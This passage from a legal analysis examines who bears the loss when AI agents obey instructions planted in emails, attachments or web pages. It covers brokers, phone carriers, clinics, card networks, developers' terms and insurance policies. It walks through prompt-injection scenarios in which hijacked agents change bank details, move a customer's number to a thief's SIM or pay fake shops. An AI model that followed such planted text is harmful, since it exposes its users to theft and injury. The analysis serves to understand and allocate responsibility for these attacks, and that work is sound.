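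Suppose a broker's agent reads clients' email and can edit their accounts. A thief sends a message containing planted instructions, the agent replaces a client's bank details, and $60,000 goes to the thief. An agent set up as FINRA suggests couldn't have made that change. The firm may also have broken Rule 3110, which is binding. It requires procedures for changing customers' details and for sending their money to other people, including a documented way to confirm with the customer or notify them. The rule makes no exception for software, so a firm that let its agent skip this step would break it regardless of FINRA's advice on AI.

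American customers generally can't sue just because a firm broke a FINRA rule. They usually claim for negligence or breach of contract in FINRA's arbitration system, where the rule helps show what a careful firm would have done. In Britain, private customers can sue directly if they lose money because a firm broke a Financial Conduct Authority conduct rule, though this applies to many of the rules rather than all of them.

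### Is it careless to use an agent, or to refuse one?

Nobody can make a model ignore every planted instruction, so a claimant might argue that it is careless to let an agent read outside documents at all. No sensible doctor would employ a human assistant who occasionally obeyed notes from strangers. The patient also had no say in the decision and no way to inspect the software.

The opposite argument goes back to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had received the weather reports by radio. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient could make the same argument against a doctor who didn't use an AI assistant and missed a drug interaction that it would have caught.

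Formal Opinion 512 accepts that lawyers may eventually need generative AI to do some tasks competently. The UK taskforce also covers potential liability for not using AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted some of the taskforce's earlier statements.

Neither argument settles the matter, as an example with invented figures shows. A clinic receives 20,000 outside records a year. Staff who copy them by hand make a medication error in 0.2%, or 40 records, while the assistant makes one in 0.05%, or 10. Attackers plant instructions in another 10 records. Even if the assistant followed all of those instructions, it would make 20 errors, half as many as the staff. But an attacker can choose the most dangerous error and try the same instructions on every clinic that uses the product,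 so the total number of errors isn't a good measure of the harm.

The clinic's third option is to use the assistant and check its riskiest changes. If 500 of the records involve a change to a high-risk drug, and each change takes two minutes to confirm, the checks would take about 17 hours a year. A court would probably expect that much effort to prevent serious bleeds, but it would be less likely to expect the clinic to confirm all 20,000 records, which would take about 667 hours.

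Courts seem more likely to fault a doctor for failing to check a change to a dangerous drug than for deciding to use an assistant. For now, a doctor who refuses to use one has little risk of being found negligent, at least in England, because many respected colleagues still work without one and *Bolam* protects a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. That protection will weaken if good evidence shows that patients do better with the assistant and the injection risk is under control.

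Lawyers may find it harder than doctors to justify the risk. The patient whose list the assistant edits also benefits from its lower error rate. A client whose documents an agent reviews risks having secrets leaked, but may benefit little if the firm keeps the savings. The firm could ask the client to accept the risk in return for a lower fee, but it would have to explain the risk properly. Formal Opinion 512 already says that standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough when a lawyer needs a client's informed consent to put confidential information into an AI tool.

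## What must a phone company answer for?

A phone company is rarely liable for just carrying a message that contains planted text. But it may also run an AI agent that can change customers' accounts. In the phone case, planted text makes a carrier's support agent move a customer's number to a thief's SIM card. American carriers have a statutory duty to protect customer information, and a customer can sue for the full loss if a carrier breaches that duty. But the customer's bank will often have to refund the stolen money first, and may struggle to recover it from the carrier. Singapore and Australia have schemes that can make carriers pay for some scams, but neither seems to cover the phone case. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a carrier's agent that acted on injected instructions.

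### Carrying a stranger's message

A phone company is a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Because it has to connect every caller and doesn't listen in, courts have long thought it unfair to hold it liable for what callers say. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a man used leased equipment to play recorded attacks on a bishop to anyone who dialled in. New York's highest court held that the phone company wasn't liable, even though the bishop had complained to it.

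Most text that agents read doesn't travel by common carriage. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, decided in 2018 that text messaging was not a common-carrier service, partly so that carriers could block spam. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about internet access in January 2025. The classification makes little difference to a victim, because Section 230 protects internet access providers as well as hosts. The EU's Digital Services Act also protects a "mere conduit", a company that transmits information without starting the transmission, choosing who receives it or altering it. Britain has a similar rule.

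In the United States, carriers must block calls and texts that appear to come from numbers nobody could be using, such as unassigned ones. Mobile carriers must also block texts from a number if the FCC notifies them that illegal texts are coming from it. These duties depend mainly on the sender's number, so they wouldn't stop a thief who sent planted text from an ordinary phone or by email.

In the phone case, the thief's document may well have crossed the carrier's network. The carrier isn't liable for transmitting it, but that protection doesn't cover what its support agent did after reading it.

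### The duty to protect customer information

Section 222 of the Communications Act requires carriers to protect the confidentiality of customers' information. It gives special protection to "customer proprietary network information", which includes whom a customer calls, when, and how their service is set up. With a few exceptions, a carrier may not use this information, disclose it or permit access to it without the customer's approval.

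A SIM swap does not obviously break this rule, because the thief's SIM card starts out empty. Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, sued AT&T after a teenager bribed a shop employee in 2018 to move Terpin's number. The teenager had password-reset messages sent to the number, got into Terpin's online accounts and stole cryptocurrency that Terpin valued at $24 million. AT&T argued that the swap had revealed only a phone number. CTIA (2023), the wireless industry's trade association, argued in a supporting brief that the swap had disclosed no protected information.

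Writing for a federal appeals court in *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, Judge Desai (2024) rejected this argument. The Act forbids carriers to "permit access" to protected information, which is broader than disclosing it. A jury could find that the thief gained access both by changing which device was linked to Terpin's account and by receiving messages meant for him. AT&T objected that the thief had requested those messages, so they weren't Terpin's. Desai compared this to a bank claiming that a credit card an impostor opened in a customer's name has nothing to do with the customer.

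The same reasoning applies to the phone case, where the thief receives the login codes the bank sends to the customer. This claim's survival matters a great deal because Terpin's other claims failed. His contract limited AT&T's liability for losses like his. His negligence claims failed because he had lost only money and the duty he relied on wasn't independent of that contract.

Section 206 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code makes a carrier that violates the Communications Act liable for "the full amount of damages sustained in consequence", plus a reasonable lawyer's fee. Under section 207, the victim can complain to the FCC or sue in federal court, but not both. The fee matters to ordinary customers because a lawyer might otherwise cost more than the amount stolen.

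### Does the Act cover what software does?

Under section 217 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, anything an "officer, agent, or other person acting for or employed by" a carrier does within the scope of their employment counts as the carrier's own act.

The wording of section 217 suggests that "agent" does not include an AI agent, though a customer might argue that it does. The phrase "or other person" implies that the agent is also a person, and the Act's definition of a person mentions individuals and organisations, not software. The section could still cover an outside company that runs the AI agent for the carrier. If that company's staff carelessly let the software skip identity checks, their carelessness would count as the carrier's.

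The customer probably doesn't need section 217 to hold the carrier liable for what the AI agent does. Section 206 covers a carrier that does something unlawful, or causes or permits it, and software that moves phone numbers is the carrier's own tool. In California, AB 316 would also prevent the carrier from arguing in its defense that the software acted autonomously.

Cases about human employees are still useful for comparison. After Terpin's case returned from appeal, the US District Court for the Central District of California rejected his attempt to hold AT&T liable under section 217 for the shop employee's acts (*Terpin v. AT&T Mobility*, 2025). The employee had taken a bribe and falsified the account record, so he was serving only himself. The court distinguished *Williams v. AT&T Mobility* (2020), in which employees who moved a customer's number for impostors were acting within the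 scope of their employment because they were trying to serve AT&T.

A hijacked support agent is more like the employees in *Williams*, because it handles the request as part of its ordinary work and treats the thief as a real customer. A carrier that replaces shop staff with software may therefore lose a defence, since software can't take a bribe or abandon the carrier's business for its own benefit.

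### What must the customer prove?

The US District Court for the Central District of California ruled that AT&T was not liable for the bribed employee's actions, but it let Terpin sue AT&T for its own conduct. FCC rules require carriers to take "reasonable measures" against unauthorised access and to "properly authenticate" customers before disclosing protected information. The court held that breaking such a rule violates the Act, and that a jury could find that AT&T had done so.

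The customer in the phone case has a good argument that the carrier's measures weren't reasonable. Prompt injection was a well-known danger, but the carrier didn't keep the identity check separate from the agent. Because the agent decided who had passed, an attacker could use injected instructions to get it to treat them as verified.

The carrier's liability is less clear if it kept a strong, separate check and the thief still defeated it. The customer would argue that a carrier hasn't properly authenticated anyone if it hands the number to an impostor. The carrier would answer that "properly" requires a sound method, not a perfect result. The privacy group EPIC has urged the FCC to state that failing to prevent a SIM swap violates section 222, which would settle the point in the customer's favour. The rules the FCC adopted in 2023 don't go that far.

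The customer must also show that the theft was a direct enough result of the violation. AT&T listed about a dozen events between its alleged failure and Terpin's loss, including the bribe, Terpin's weak account security and a file of passwords that Microsoft's software had kept in an online trash folder. The court thought a jury could decide either way. AT&T had itself warned customers that SIM swaps could give thieves access to their financial accounts, so the court concluded that the danger "was not just foreseeable; AT&T foresaw it". It sent the parties to a settlement conference and set a trial for March 2026 in case they didn't settle. The ruling means that such a claim can reach a jury, but the court didn't decide whether AT&T owed Terpin $24 million.

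The customer in the phone case has far fewer causal steps to prove. The agent moves the number, the bank sends a code to it, and the thief uses the code to take the money. There is no bribe, and the customer hasn't left a list of passwords where a thief could find it.

### The $33 million award against T-Mobile

Another victim, Joseph Jones, won his case in private arbitration. In February 2020, a 17-year-old in Canada and an accomplice took over Jones's T-Mobile number and stole cryptocurrency worth nearly $37 million at the time. The arbitrator found that T-Mobile had violated the Communications Act, according to Daily Journal's *Greenberg Glusker secures $33M award from T-Mobile in SIM swap* (2025). According to PhoneArena's *A court document T-Mobile didn't want customers to see*, the arbitrator also found the theft foreseeable but held T-Mobile liable for only half the damages, because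 Jones hadn't done everything he could to protect himself. Half came to about $26.6 million because the cryptocurrency had risen in value. Greenberg Glusker (2025), the law firm that represented Jones, reports that lawyers' fees, costs and interest added more than $6.5 million, and that T-Mobile paid promptly.

Commsrisk's *T‑Mobile US Has Known Since 2005* describes how the thieves phoned a randomly chosen shop, pretended to be from T-Mobile and talked an employee into giving up login details. One of them said it was then as if he were "an unsupervised T‑Mobile employee in any store". A thief who hijacks an AI support agent gains similar power without deceiving a person.

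T-Mobile also had warning signs. Commsrisk reports that the company knew of 27,000 customers who had suffered unauthorised SIM swaps since 2016. The thieves had already used the same SIM card for eight other swaps that day, and a fraud analyst had noticed some of them. T-Mobile had not let its analysts disable employee logins that thieves repeatedly abused. The analyst reversed the swap of Jones's number within 16 minutes, but the money had gone. A carrier that monitors its AI agent but can't quickly switch it off would be making the same mistake, and a document whose injected instructions worked once might keep working on the agent.

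An arbitrator's award doesn't bind courts, and Jones had unusually large losses and unusually good evidence. But the award gives carriers a figure to consider when they decide how much power to give a support agent.

### The FCC's SIM-swap rules and its power to fine

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules on SIM swaps that require carriers to notify customers immediately whenever someone asks to move the customer's number (FCC, 2023). According to HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port-Out Requests* (2023), carriers must also confirm the requester's identity first, have a process for failed attempts, let customers lock their accounts, train staff and keep records.

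The rules also require carriers to prevent employees who answer customers from seeing protected information until the customer has passed the identity check. This rule would work well for AI agents, but because it mentions employees, a carrier could argue that it doesn't apply to software. Even so, the carrier must confirm the requester's identity whether a person or a program handles the request.

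Carriers don't yet have to comply with the FCC's new rules on SIM swapping and port-out fraud. In July 2024 the FCC suspended all of them until the White House budget office finishes reviewing their paperwork requirements and the FCC announces a start date, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The FCC doesn't appear to have announced one. The older duties to take reasonable measures and authenticate customers still apply, and a customer could cite the suspended rules as evidence of what the FCC considers reasonable. A carrier that complied with the new rules could still be liable, because the FCC stated that customers keep their other legal remedies.

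The FCC can also fine carriers. In 2024 it fined AT&T and Verizon a total of more than $100 million for failing to protect customers' location data as section 222 requires. The carriers argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury before the FCC could fine them. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8 to 1 on 4 June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026).

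The decision preserves the FCC's procedure but makes clear that its orders have limited force. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026), the justices regarded the orders as statements of the FCC's views that don't conclusively resolve a dispute. If a carrier refuses to pay, the government must sue to collect, and the carrier can then have a jury. A fine over a hijacked support agent would therefore be possible but slow, and the money would go to the government, not the customer.

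### Dividing the loss between the carrier and the bank

Suppose the thief in the phone case takes $20,000 from the customer's personal bank account. The thief obtained the login codes by fraud and made the transfer himself, so the bank must usually refund all but $50. The customer can't normally collect the same money again from the carrier, so the remaining dispute is between the bank and the carrier.

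The bank could argue that it is a person "injured" by the carrier's violation and sue under section 206. The US District Court for the Central District of California said, as an example, that if the theft had left Terpin unable to pay his creditors, their losses would have been too indirect. That reasoning would hurt the bank's claim. The bank would answer that it is much closer to the theft than a creditor, because the thief used the stolen codes on the bank. But section 222 protects the carrier's customers, and the bank is not suing as one of them.

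The bank might do better by taking over the customer's own claim. Under a doctrine called subrogation, someone who pays for a loss can sometimes take the victim's place and sue the party primarily responsible. The carrier would object that the bank was only performing its own legal duty when it paid, and that the bank chose to rely on codes sent by text. Security guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have classed such codes as a "restricted" method since 2017 because of risks like SIM swaps.

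Both companies could have prevented the loss. The bank could have used an app or a security key, and it could have delayed a large transfer made soon after a password reset. But it had no control over the carrier's support agent. EPIC argues that carriers are best placed to stop SIM swaps but do little because other people suffer the losses. The FCC, however, thought it "would be inequitable" to make carriers alone bear the financial harm. A court that could divide the $20,000 freely would probably make both companies pay, and would assign a large share to a carrier that had no separate identity check. American law gives the bank no sure way to get that result, so the bank may bear nearly all of the loss.

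The carrier is more exposed when no bank has to pay, as the table shows.

| Where the thief takes $20,000 from | What the bank pays | What the carrier may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A personal bank account | At least $19,950 | Up to the whole loss if the bank can take over the customer's claim, otherwise little |
| A business bank account | $20,000 or nothing, depending on Article 4A | Up to $20,000 if the bank doesn't refund it |
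| A cryptocurrency wallet that the customer controls | Nothing | Up to $20,000, perhaps less a share for the customer's own carelessness |

The business customer has a better case against its bank here than in the invoice case. Under Article 4A, it can recover by proving that the fraud didn't come through its own people, systems or information. The thief got the code through the carrier's mistake, and the business can use the carrier's records to prove it. The bank might still argue that the thief learned the username or some other detail from the business.

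In the EU, the customer would have a claim against the carrier under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data secure and lets individuals claim compensation for financial loss. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate and isn't excused just because criminals caused the damage. That makes a claim over a hijacked agent hard for a carrier to defend. Britain has kept the same right to compensation, though the judgment doesn't bind its courts. As in the United States, the customer's bank would normally refund the money first, and carriers pay nothing under Britain's APP scheme.

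### Singapore: bank first, then carrier, then customer

Singapore has a simpler method of dividing some losses between banks and carriers. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which the country's financial and telecoms regulators issued as guidelines in October 2024, took effect on 16 December 2024. It assigns the whole loss to one party by asking three things in order:

1. Did the bank fail in any of its listed duties? If so, the bank pays everything.
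2. If the bank did its part, did the carrier fail in any of its own duties? If so, the carrier pays everything.
3. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss, but can still complain to a dispute-resolution body or sue.

The bank comes first because it looks after the customer's money. It must impose a 12-hour wait on high-risk activities after somebody activates a new digital security token, the software that approves payments. It must also send immediate alerts about outgoing payments, run a 24-hour reporting line and let customers freeze their accounts. Since June 2025, it has also had to watch for thieves rapidly emptying accounts. If more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, the bank must hold further payments or block them until it has checked with the customer.

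The carrier's duties concern text messages. It must block texts that display a company's name unless they come from an authorised distributor, and filter out texts that contain known malicious links. If a customer lost S$30,000 to a fake bank text that got through because the carrier had switched off its filter, the carrier would owe the full amount, as long as the bank had met its own duties. The carrier would owe nothing if the thief had used email instead.

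The Framework covers only scams in which a fraudster poses as a legitimate organisation, tricks the customer into opening a link and entering login details on a fake website, and then uses those details to make payments the customer didn't authorise. It excludes payments that victims make themselves, such as those in investment scams. It also excludes malware and cases where the victim gives login details directly to the fraudster, for example over the phone.

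The invoice case falls outside the Framework because nobody entered login details on a fake site. The phone case also falls outside it, because the thief deceived the carrier and never contacted the customer. Moving a number to the wrong SIM card also doesn't breach the carrier's listed duties.

The case that would come closest to qualifying under the Framework is one where an agent opened a phishing link and typed its user's password into a fake bank page. The customer could argue that the agent was only a tool for reading messages and filling in forms, so the fraudster used it to deceive the customer. The bank would reply that the Framework requires a deceived consumer, and that a hijacked program is more like malware. The customer has the better argument if the fake page would also have fooled a person, but the bank's comparison with malware is hard to rebut if the page worked only because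 of hidden instructions.

### Australia: penalties and shared compensation

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 covers many more types of scam but doesn't guarantee a refund. It requires businesses in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, share information about them, and handle complaints. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and certain online platforms as the first sectors.

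For the most serious breaches, a company can owe the government about A$52.7 million at the rate that applied when the Act passed, or three times what it gained from the breach if that is more. If a court can't calculate the gain, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach instead.

A victim must first complain to the business. If that fails, the government plans for the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which already handles disputes with banks, to hear complaints about all three sectors. A victim can also sue for losses caused by a breach. If both a bank and a carrier failed in their duties, a court can make each pay according to its share of the responsibility, which is more flexible than Singapore's method. For example, it might order the bank to pay 60% of a A$20,000 loss and the carrier 40%. If neither broke the rules, the victim gets nothing under the Act.

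The Act became law in February 2025, but its duties bind a company only after a minister designates the company's sector. In November 2025, the Australian Treasury said it planned to start designating sectors in mid-2026 and phase in detailed rules afterwards. A victim therefore needs to check which duties applied to each company on the day of the scam.

The Act defines a scam broadly, as a direct or indirect attempt to engage a consumer that involves deception and would cause loss if it succeeded. Small businesses count as consumers. The business in the invoice case could argue that the thief tried to engage it by sending a false invoice, regardless of whether a person or a program opened the email. The definition supports this argument because it includes indirect attempts and doesn't require the attempt to succeed. A bank would answer that hidden text is meant to deceive software, and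 that the Act concerns the deception of people. The business has a better chance than under the British scheme, but it must still prove that the bank or another regulated company failed to take reasonable steps.

The phone case probably isn't a scam under the Act, because the thief dealt only with the carrier. The government distinguished scams from frauds that require no action by the consumer, such as the use of a stolen card. A separate rule, in force since 2022, is more useful to the customer. It requires Australian carriers to confirm a customer's identity in more than one way before high-risk changes such as a SIM swap. A carrier whose agent moved a number because of text in an attachment would very likely have broken that rule, and the customer could complain to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman.

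## Can contracts or insurance move the loss to someone else?

Whoever first bears a loss in law may be able to pass it on through a contract or insurance. A developer's terms may make the user responsible for whatever an agent does, and in the invoice case, developers' standard terms leave nearly all of the loss with the business that used the agent. Terms like these can't stop an injured patient from suing, but they can determine which company pays. A card issuer may recover a refund from the shop. Insurance may cover a stolen payment, though many policies are written for thefts in which a person was deceived. No court appears to have applied any of these contracts to an agent that obeyed injected instructions.

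### Who answers for the agent under developers' terms?

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions OpenAI's agents take "on your behalf", including purchases. Users must also set limits and review what the agents do. The clause doesn't mention injected instructions. Google's December 2025 terms for *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for "all actions they perform". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the user responsible for "all Actions".

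Microsoft is more open about the danger. *Using Copilot Tasks* warns that Copilot Tasks, Microsoft's consumer agent that browses websites and runs errands, may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". Microsoft advises users to watch the task and stop it if it visits an unexpected site. Copilot normally asks for approval before paying, but for a recurring task it may collect approvals during setup so the task can run unattended. A user who schedules monthly bill payments this way could approve payment of a false bill before a thief writes it.

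Microsoft's (2025) Copilot terms of use make the user "solely responsible" for what Copilot does at their request and for the consequences. The same terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although it can pay bills. Microsoft refers payment disputes to the customer's bank or card issuer, and OpenAI tells users to raise errors there too. But several American banks' November 2026 terms treat the agent's acts as the customer's own, so each company may refer the customer to another.

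The user can argue that some hijacked payments fall outside these clauses. Microsoft's clause covers tasks that Copilot performs "on your behalf at your request". That wording fits the false invoice better than the dinner example, in which the user never requested the transfer to a stranger. Courts often read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, and in Britain the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the reading that most favours the consumer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide that neither side counts as the drafter, in an attempt to avoid the general rule.

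### Caps and indemnities

The terms also limit what a customer can recover from the developer. Many contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The table includes OpenAI's January 2026 consumer terms, which don't apply in Britain or the European Economic Area, and the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which OpenAI has since updated.

| Terms | Most the developer pays the customer | Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover |
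|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | None, unless the user is a business |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | Any related to the customer's use |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Those related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
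| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Those related to the customer's inputs or data, or to use that breaks certain rules |

Suppose a business pays $30 a month for an agent, and the agent sends $40,000 to a thief. If the developer was careless but not grossly so, the business could recover at most $360 under either set of business terms. Developers often release agent features as previews, which have tighter limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for test versions at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and the OpenAI agreement excludes it completely.

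The business might not get even the $360, because both companies also exclude "consequential" losses, those that follow only indirectly from the breach. The business would argue that money sent to the wrong account is a direct loss, but American courts have sometimes read the exclusion broadly. In *Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into a marketing company's systems and exposed a customer's email list. A federal appeals court treated the list's lost value as consequential, so the customer couldn't recover it.

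OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms protect business customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but offer no similar protection when an agent pays a thief or harms a patient.

The customer's own indemnity could cost it far more than the lost payment. Suppose a health-software company builds the medication assistant on OpenAI's model, and the injured patient wins €100,000 from OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask the software company for the full amount, because the claim relates to that company's application and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

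The indemnity that customers give Anthropic is narrower, but it covers claims related to "Inputs", which include anything the customer's software submits to the model. The altered medical record reached the model that way, so the software company might have to pay because of the thief's text. The company would argue that the patient's claim was about the model's behavior rather than the input. Courts also tend to want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness, and the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's violation of the law.

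### When the terms fail

A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it, so the patient can sue the developer for the full loss wherever product liability or negligence law allows. The indemnity only affects how the companies divide the loss afterwards. If the software company has just €40,000, the developer must pay the other €60,000 itself.

Terms that limit liability for injury often fail even against people who agreed to them. In Britain, a business can't exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) on product liability has a similar rule for injuries from new products, though a court would first have to accept that the software was a product.

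Financial losses get less protection. British and EU consumers aren't bound by unfair terms. Broadly, a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and tilts the contract heavily against the consumer. A clause that makes a consumer pay for every hijacked transaction, including those a basic safeguard would have stopped, could well be unfair. A court might accept a clause that holds users responsible for payments they had reviewed.

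A British business can usually challenge a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 if they are unreasonable. A court would consider each side's bargaining power, and a shop with three employees can't negotiate with a leading AI developer. But under Anthropic's business terms, Irish law governs contracts with British customers, and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. The 1977 Act then generally applies only if Irish law was chosen mainly to avoid it, and Irish law has no equivalent general test for services sold to businesses.

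American courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, which usually means that one side had no real choice and the result is extremely one-sided. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes suggestions that terms placing all responsibility on users could be challenged on this ground. A consumer has some chance of succeeding with this argument, but courts seldom release a business from a price or risk it accepted. California law also prevents a company from excluding liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Failing to stop an injection is neither, although hiding a known flaw from customers might be fraud.

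The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a contract can't remove the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's right to undo some mistaken orders. But that right probably doesn't cover an agent that acted on planted text, and it gives the user no claim against the developer.

Large customers can also negotiate their contracts, whereas the business in the invoice case has to accept the standard terms. Contracts for business software often set a higher liability cap for security failures, and a bank buying agents for thousands of employees could ask for that cap to expressly cover injected instructions.

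### How card networks pass a loss along

Visa, Mastercard and American Express have contractual rules for dividing losses, which apply on top of the law. In the laptop example, suppose the hijacked agent spends $4,000 at the honest shop by card. If the cardholder reports the purchase as unauthorised, the issuer (the bank that provided the card) normally refunds the money. It may then reverse the payment through a chargeback, which takes the $4,000 from the shop's bank, and that bank takes it from the shop. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the shop can contest the chargeback by producing enough evidence that the purchase was properly authorised and authenticated. The networks also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised purchases, subject to conditions, so many customers don't pay even the $50 that American law allows.

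Authentication can shift the loss from the shop to the card issuer. If the issuer confirmed the cardholder's identity through its app, for example, it generally can't charge a fraudulent purchase back to the shop. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally also carries the fraud risk when an agent authenticates properly and pays with a valid token, a substitute card number with limits on where or how it can be used. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay and argues openly on behalf of merchants, but this account fits the card networks' ordinary practice.

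A hijacked agent makes it harder to say whether there was a fraud. The card rules handle stolen credentials fairly well, but Suresh says they don't clearly cover a customer's complaint that an agent "acted outside what they authorized". In the laptop example, a criminal caused the purchase, yet the agent and its token were real. The customer would call this fraud, while the issuer would prefer to treat it as a dispute between the customer and the developer. The shop did nothing wrong on either view, but it may lose the $4,000 if it can't prove what the customer authorised, since issuers tend to side with cardholders.

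All three networks have launched programmes for agents:

- Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect, which began as a pilot in April 2026, handles agents' registration, verification and tokens. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Framework lets banks check an agent's credentials.
- Mastercard's Agent Pay links a token to a particular agent, a customer's account and the customer's instructions.
- American Express introduced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, which promises to back purchases that cardholders make through registered agents.

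If its promise covers agents that follow injected instructions, the American Express programme is the most useful to a victim because it offers money as well as identification. It doesn't settle how much of the loss the shop must bear. Suresh reports that the networks have not yet changed who bears the loss for agent purchases in general. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on agents, but it writes specifications and can't decide who pays.

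On 24 September 2026, six major banks warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They feared that agents would expose card details and weaken payment security, and that agents were outpacing consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks have a financial interest in raising these concerns, because card issuers pay for fraud on authenticated purchases. But the concern about standards is fair, since the networks launched their programmes before settling who pays when an agent goes wrong.

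### What a signed instruction proves

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, stores the user's instructions in digitally signed documents called mandates. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

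Davis Wright Tremaine describes two kinds of mandate. An Intent Mandate records what the user told the agent to do, such as buying a carry-on bag for no more than $300. A Cart Mandate records the specific purchase, whether the user approved it or the agent made it within those limits. If planted text led the agent to order $4,000 of laptops, the Intent Mandate would show that the order went beyond the user's instructions. A payment system that checked the mandate could refuse the order, and if the order went through anyway, the user would have good evidence for a refund.

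The mandate is much less useful if the thief stays within its limits. Planted text might steer the agent to a fake shop selling the bag for $290. The price is allowed and the signatures are valid. The signatures prove what the user permitted, but they don't record the web page that led the agent to choose that shop. Asking the user to approve the cart may not help either, because the agent could present the fake shop as the best offer. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment of an AI browser, makes the related point that a hijacked agent uses its user's own login, so its activity looks legitimate to other systems.

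A signed mandate could even damage the customer's case, because a bank or shop could use it to show that the customer gave the agent wide discretion. That is often the strongest reason for treating a payment as authorised. Narrow mandates protect customers better. If the business in the invoice case had signed a mandate to pay one supplier at one account number, a payment to the thief's new account would have failed the check.

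### Which insurance policy would respond?

Different policies cover the three cases, and having one of them doesn't mean having the others.

| Type of insurance | What it mainly covers | Where it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The policyholder's own stolen money or property | The business that pays a false invoice |
| Cyber | Costs and claims after a security failure or data leak, sometimes with limited cover for stolen payments | The carrier whose support agent gives away a number |
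| Professional | Clients' or patients' claims over mistakes in professional work, with a version for technology companies | The doctor, the law firm and possibly the developer |
| Product or general liability | Claims for injury or property damage | The developer of the medication assistant |

A policy for professional mistakes probably won't replace money stolen from the professional's own account, and a crime policy won't compensate an injured patient. The type of policy matters less to some victims. State-backed schemes cover negligence claims against the NHS in England, and English solicitors must carry professional insurance on minimum terms that allow only certain exclusions. A client whose settlement strategy leaked therefore has a reasonable prospect of being paid if the firm is liable.

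### Is fooling an agent "computer fraud"?

Crime policies often cover "computer fraud", and insurers have argued that this means hacking, not a misleading email that leads an employee to make a payment. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a thief sent a software company emails that appeared to come from its president, and employees wired about $4.8 million abroad. The policy covered fraudulently entering data into a computer system or changing the data in it. A federal appeals court held that the insurer had to pay because the thief had used computer code to make the email system display a false sender. The court also held that the loss was direct even though employees had made the transfer. The decision was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts.

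*American Tooling v. Travelers* (2018) is closer to the invoice case. A thief posing as a supplier emailed new bank details to a Michigan manufacturer, and the manufacturer sent the thief about $834,000. The manufacturer's policy defined computer fraud as using a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. Another federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer and refused to limit those words to hacking.

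The case for cover seems stronger when the thief deceives an AI agent. Injected instructions are data put into a computer system to change what it does, so they fit the wording in *Medidata* better than a false sender's name does. The theft is also more direct, because no employee acts between the email and the payment. An insurer would reply that the email system worked normally, that nobody altered the agent's program, and that the agent had permission to pay. It could cite *Apache v. Great American* (2016), in which a third appeals court denied cover because the thief's email was only incidental to a payment that employees had authorised. The planted text is harder to treat as incidental when an agent pays, because the fraud consists of nothing else.

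An exclusion can also stop applying when software replaces an employee. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018), a seafood importer's employees entered a thief's bank details into its records. The importer lost the case because its policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use its system. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so an insurer would struggle to apply the same exclusion to data the agent entered.

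Many insurers now offer separate "social engineering" cover for payments that employees are tricked into making, usually with a much lower limit. In *Mississippi Silicon v. Axis* (2021), a manufacturer lost about $1 million but received only $100,000 under such cover. Its larger computer fraud cover did not apply because it required a transfer made without the company's "knowledge or consent", and employees had approved the payments. If an AI agent made a payment overnight, the business could argue that nobody there knew about it, while the insurer would argue that the business consented in advance by giving the agent authority.

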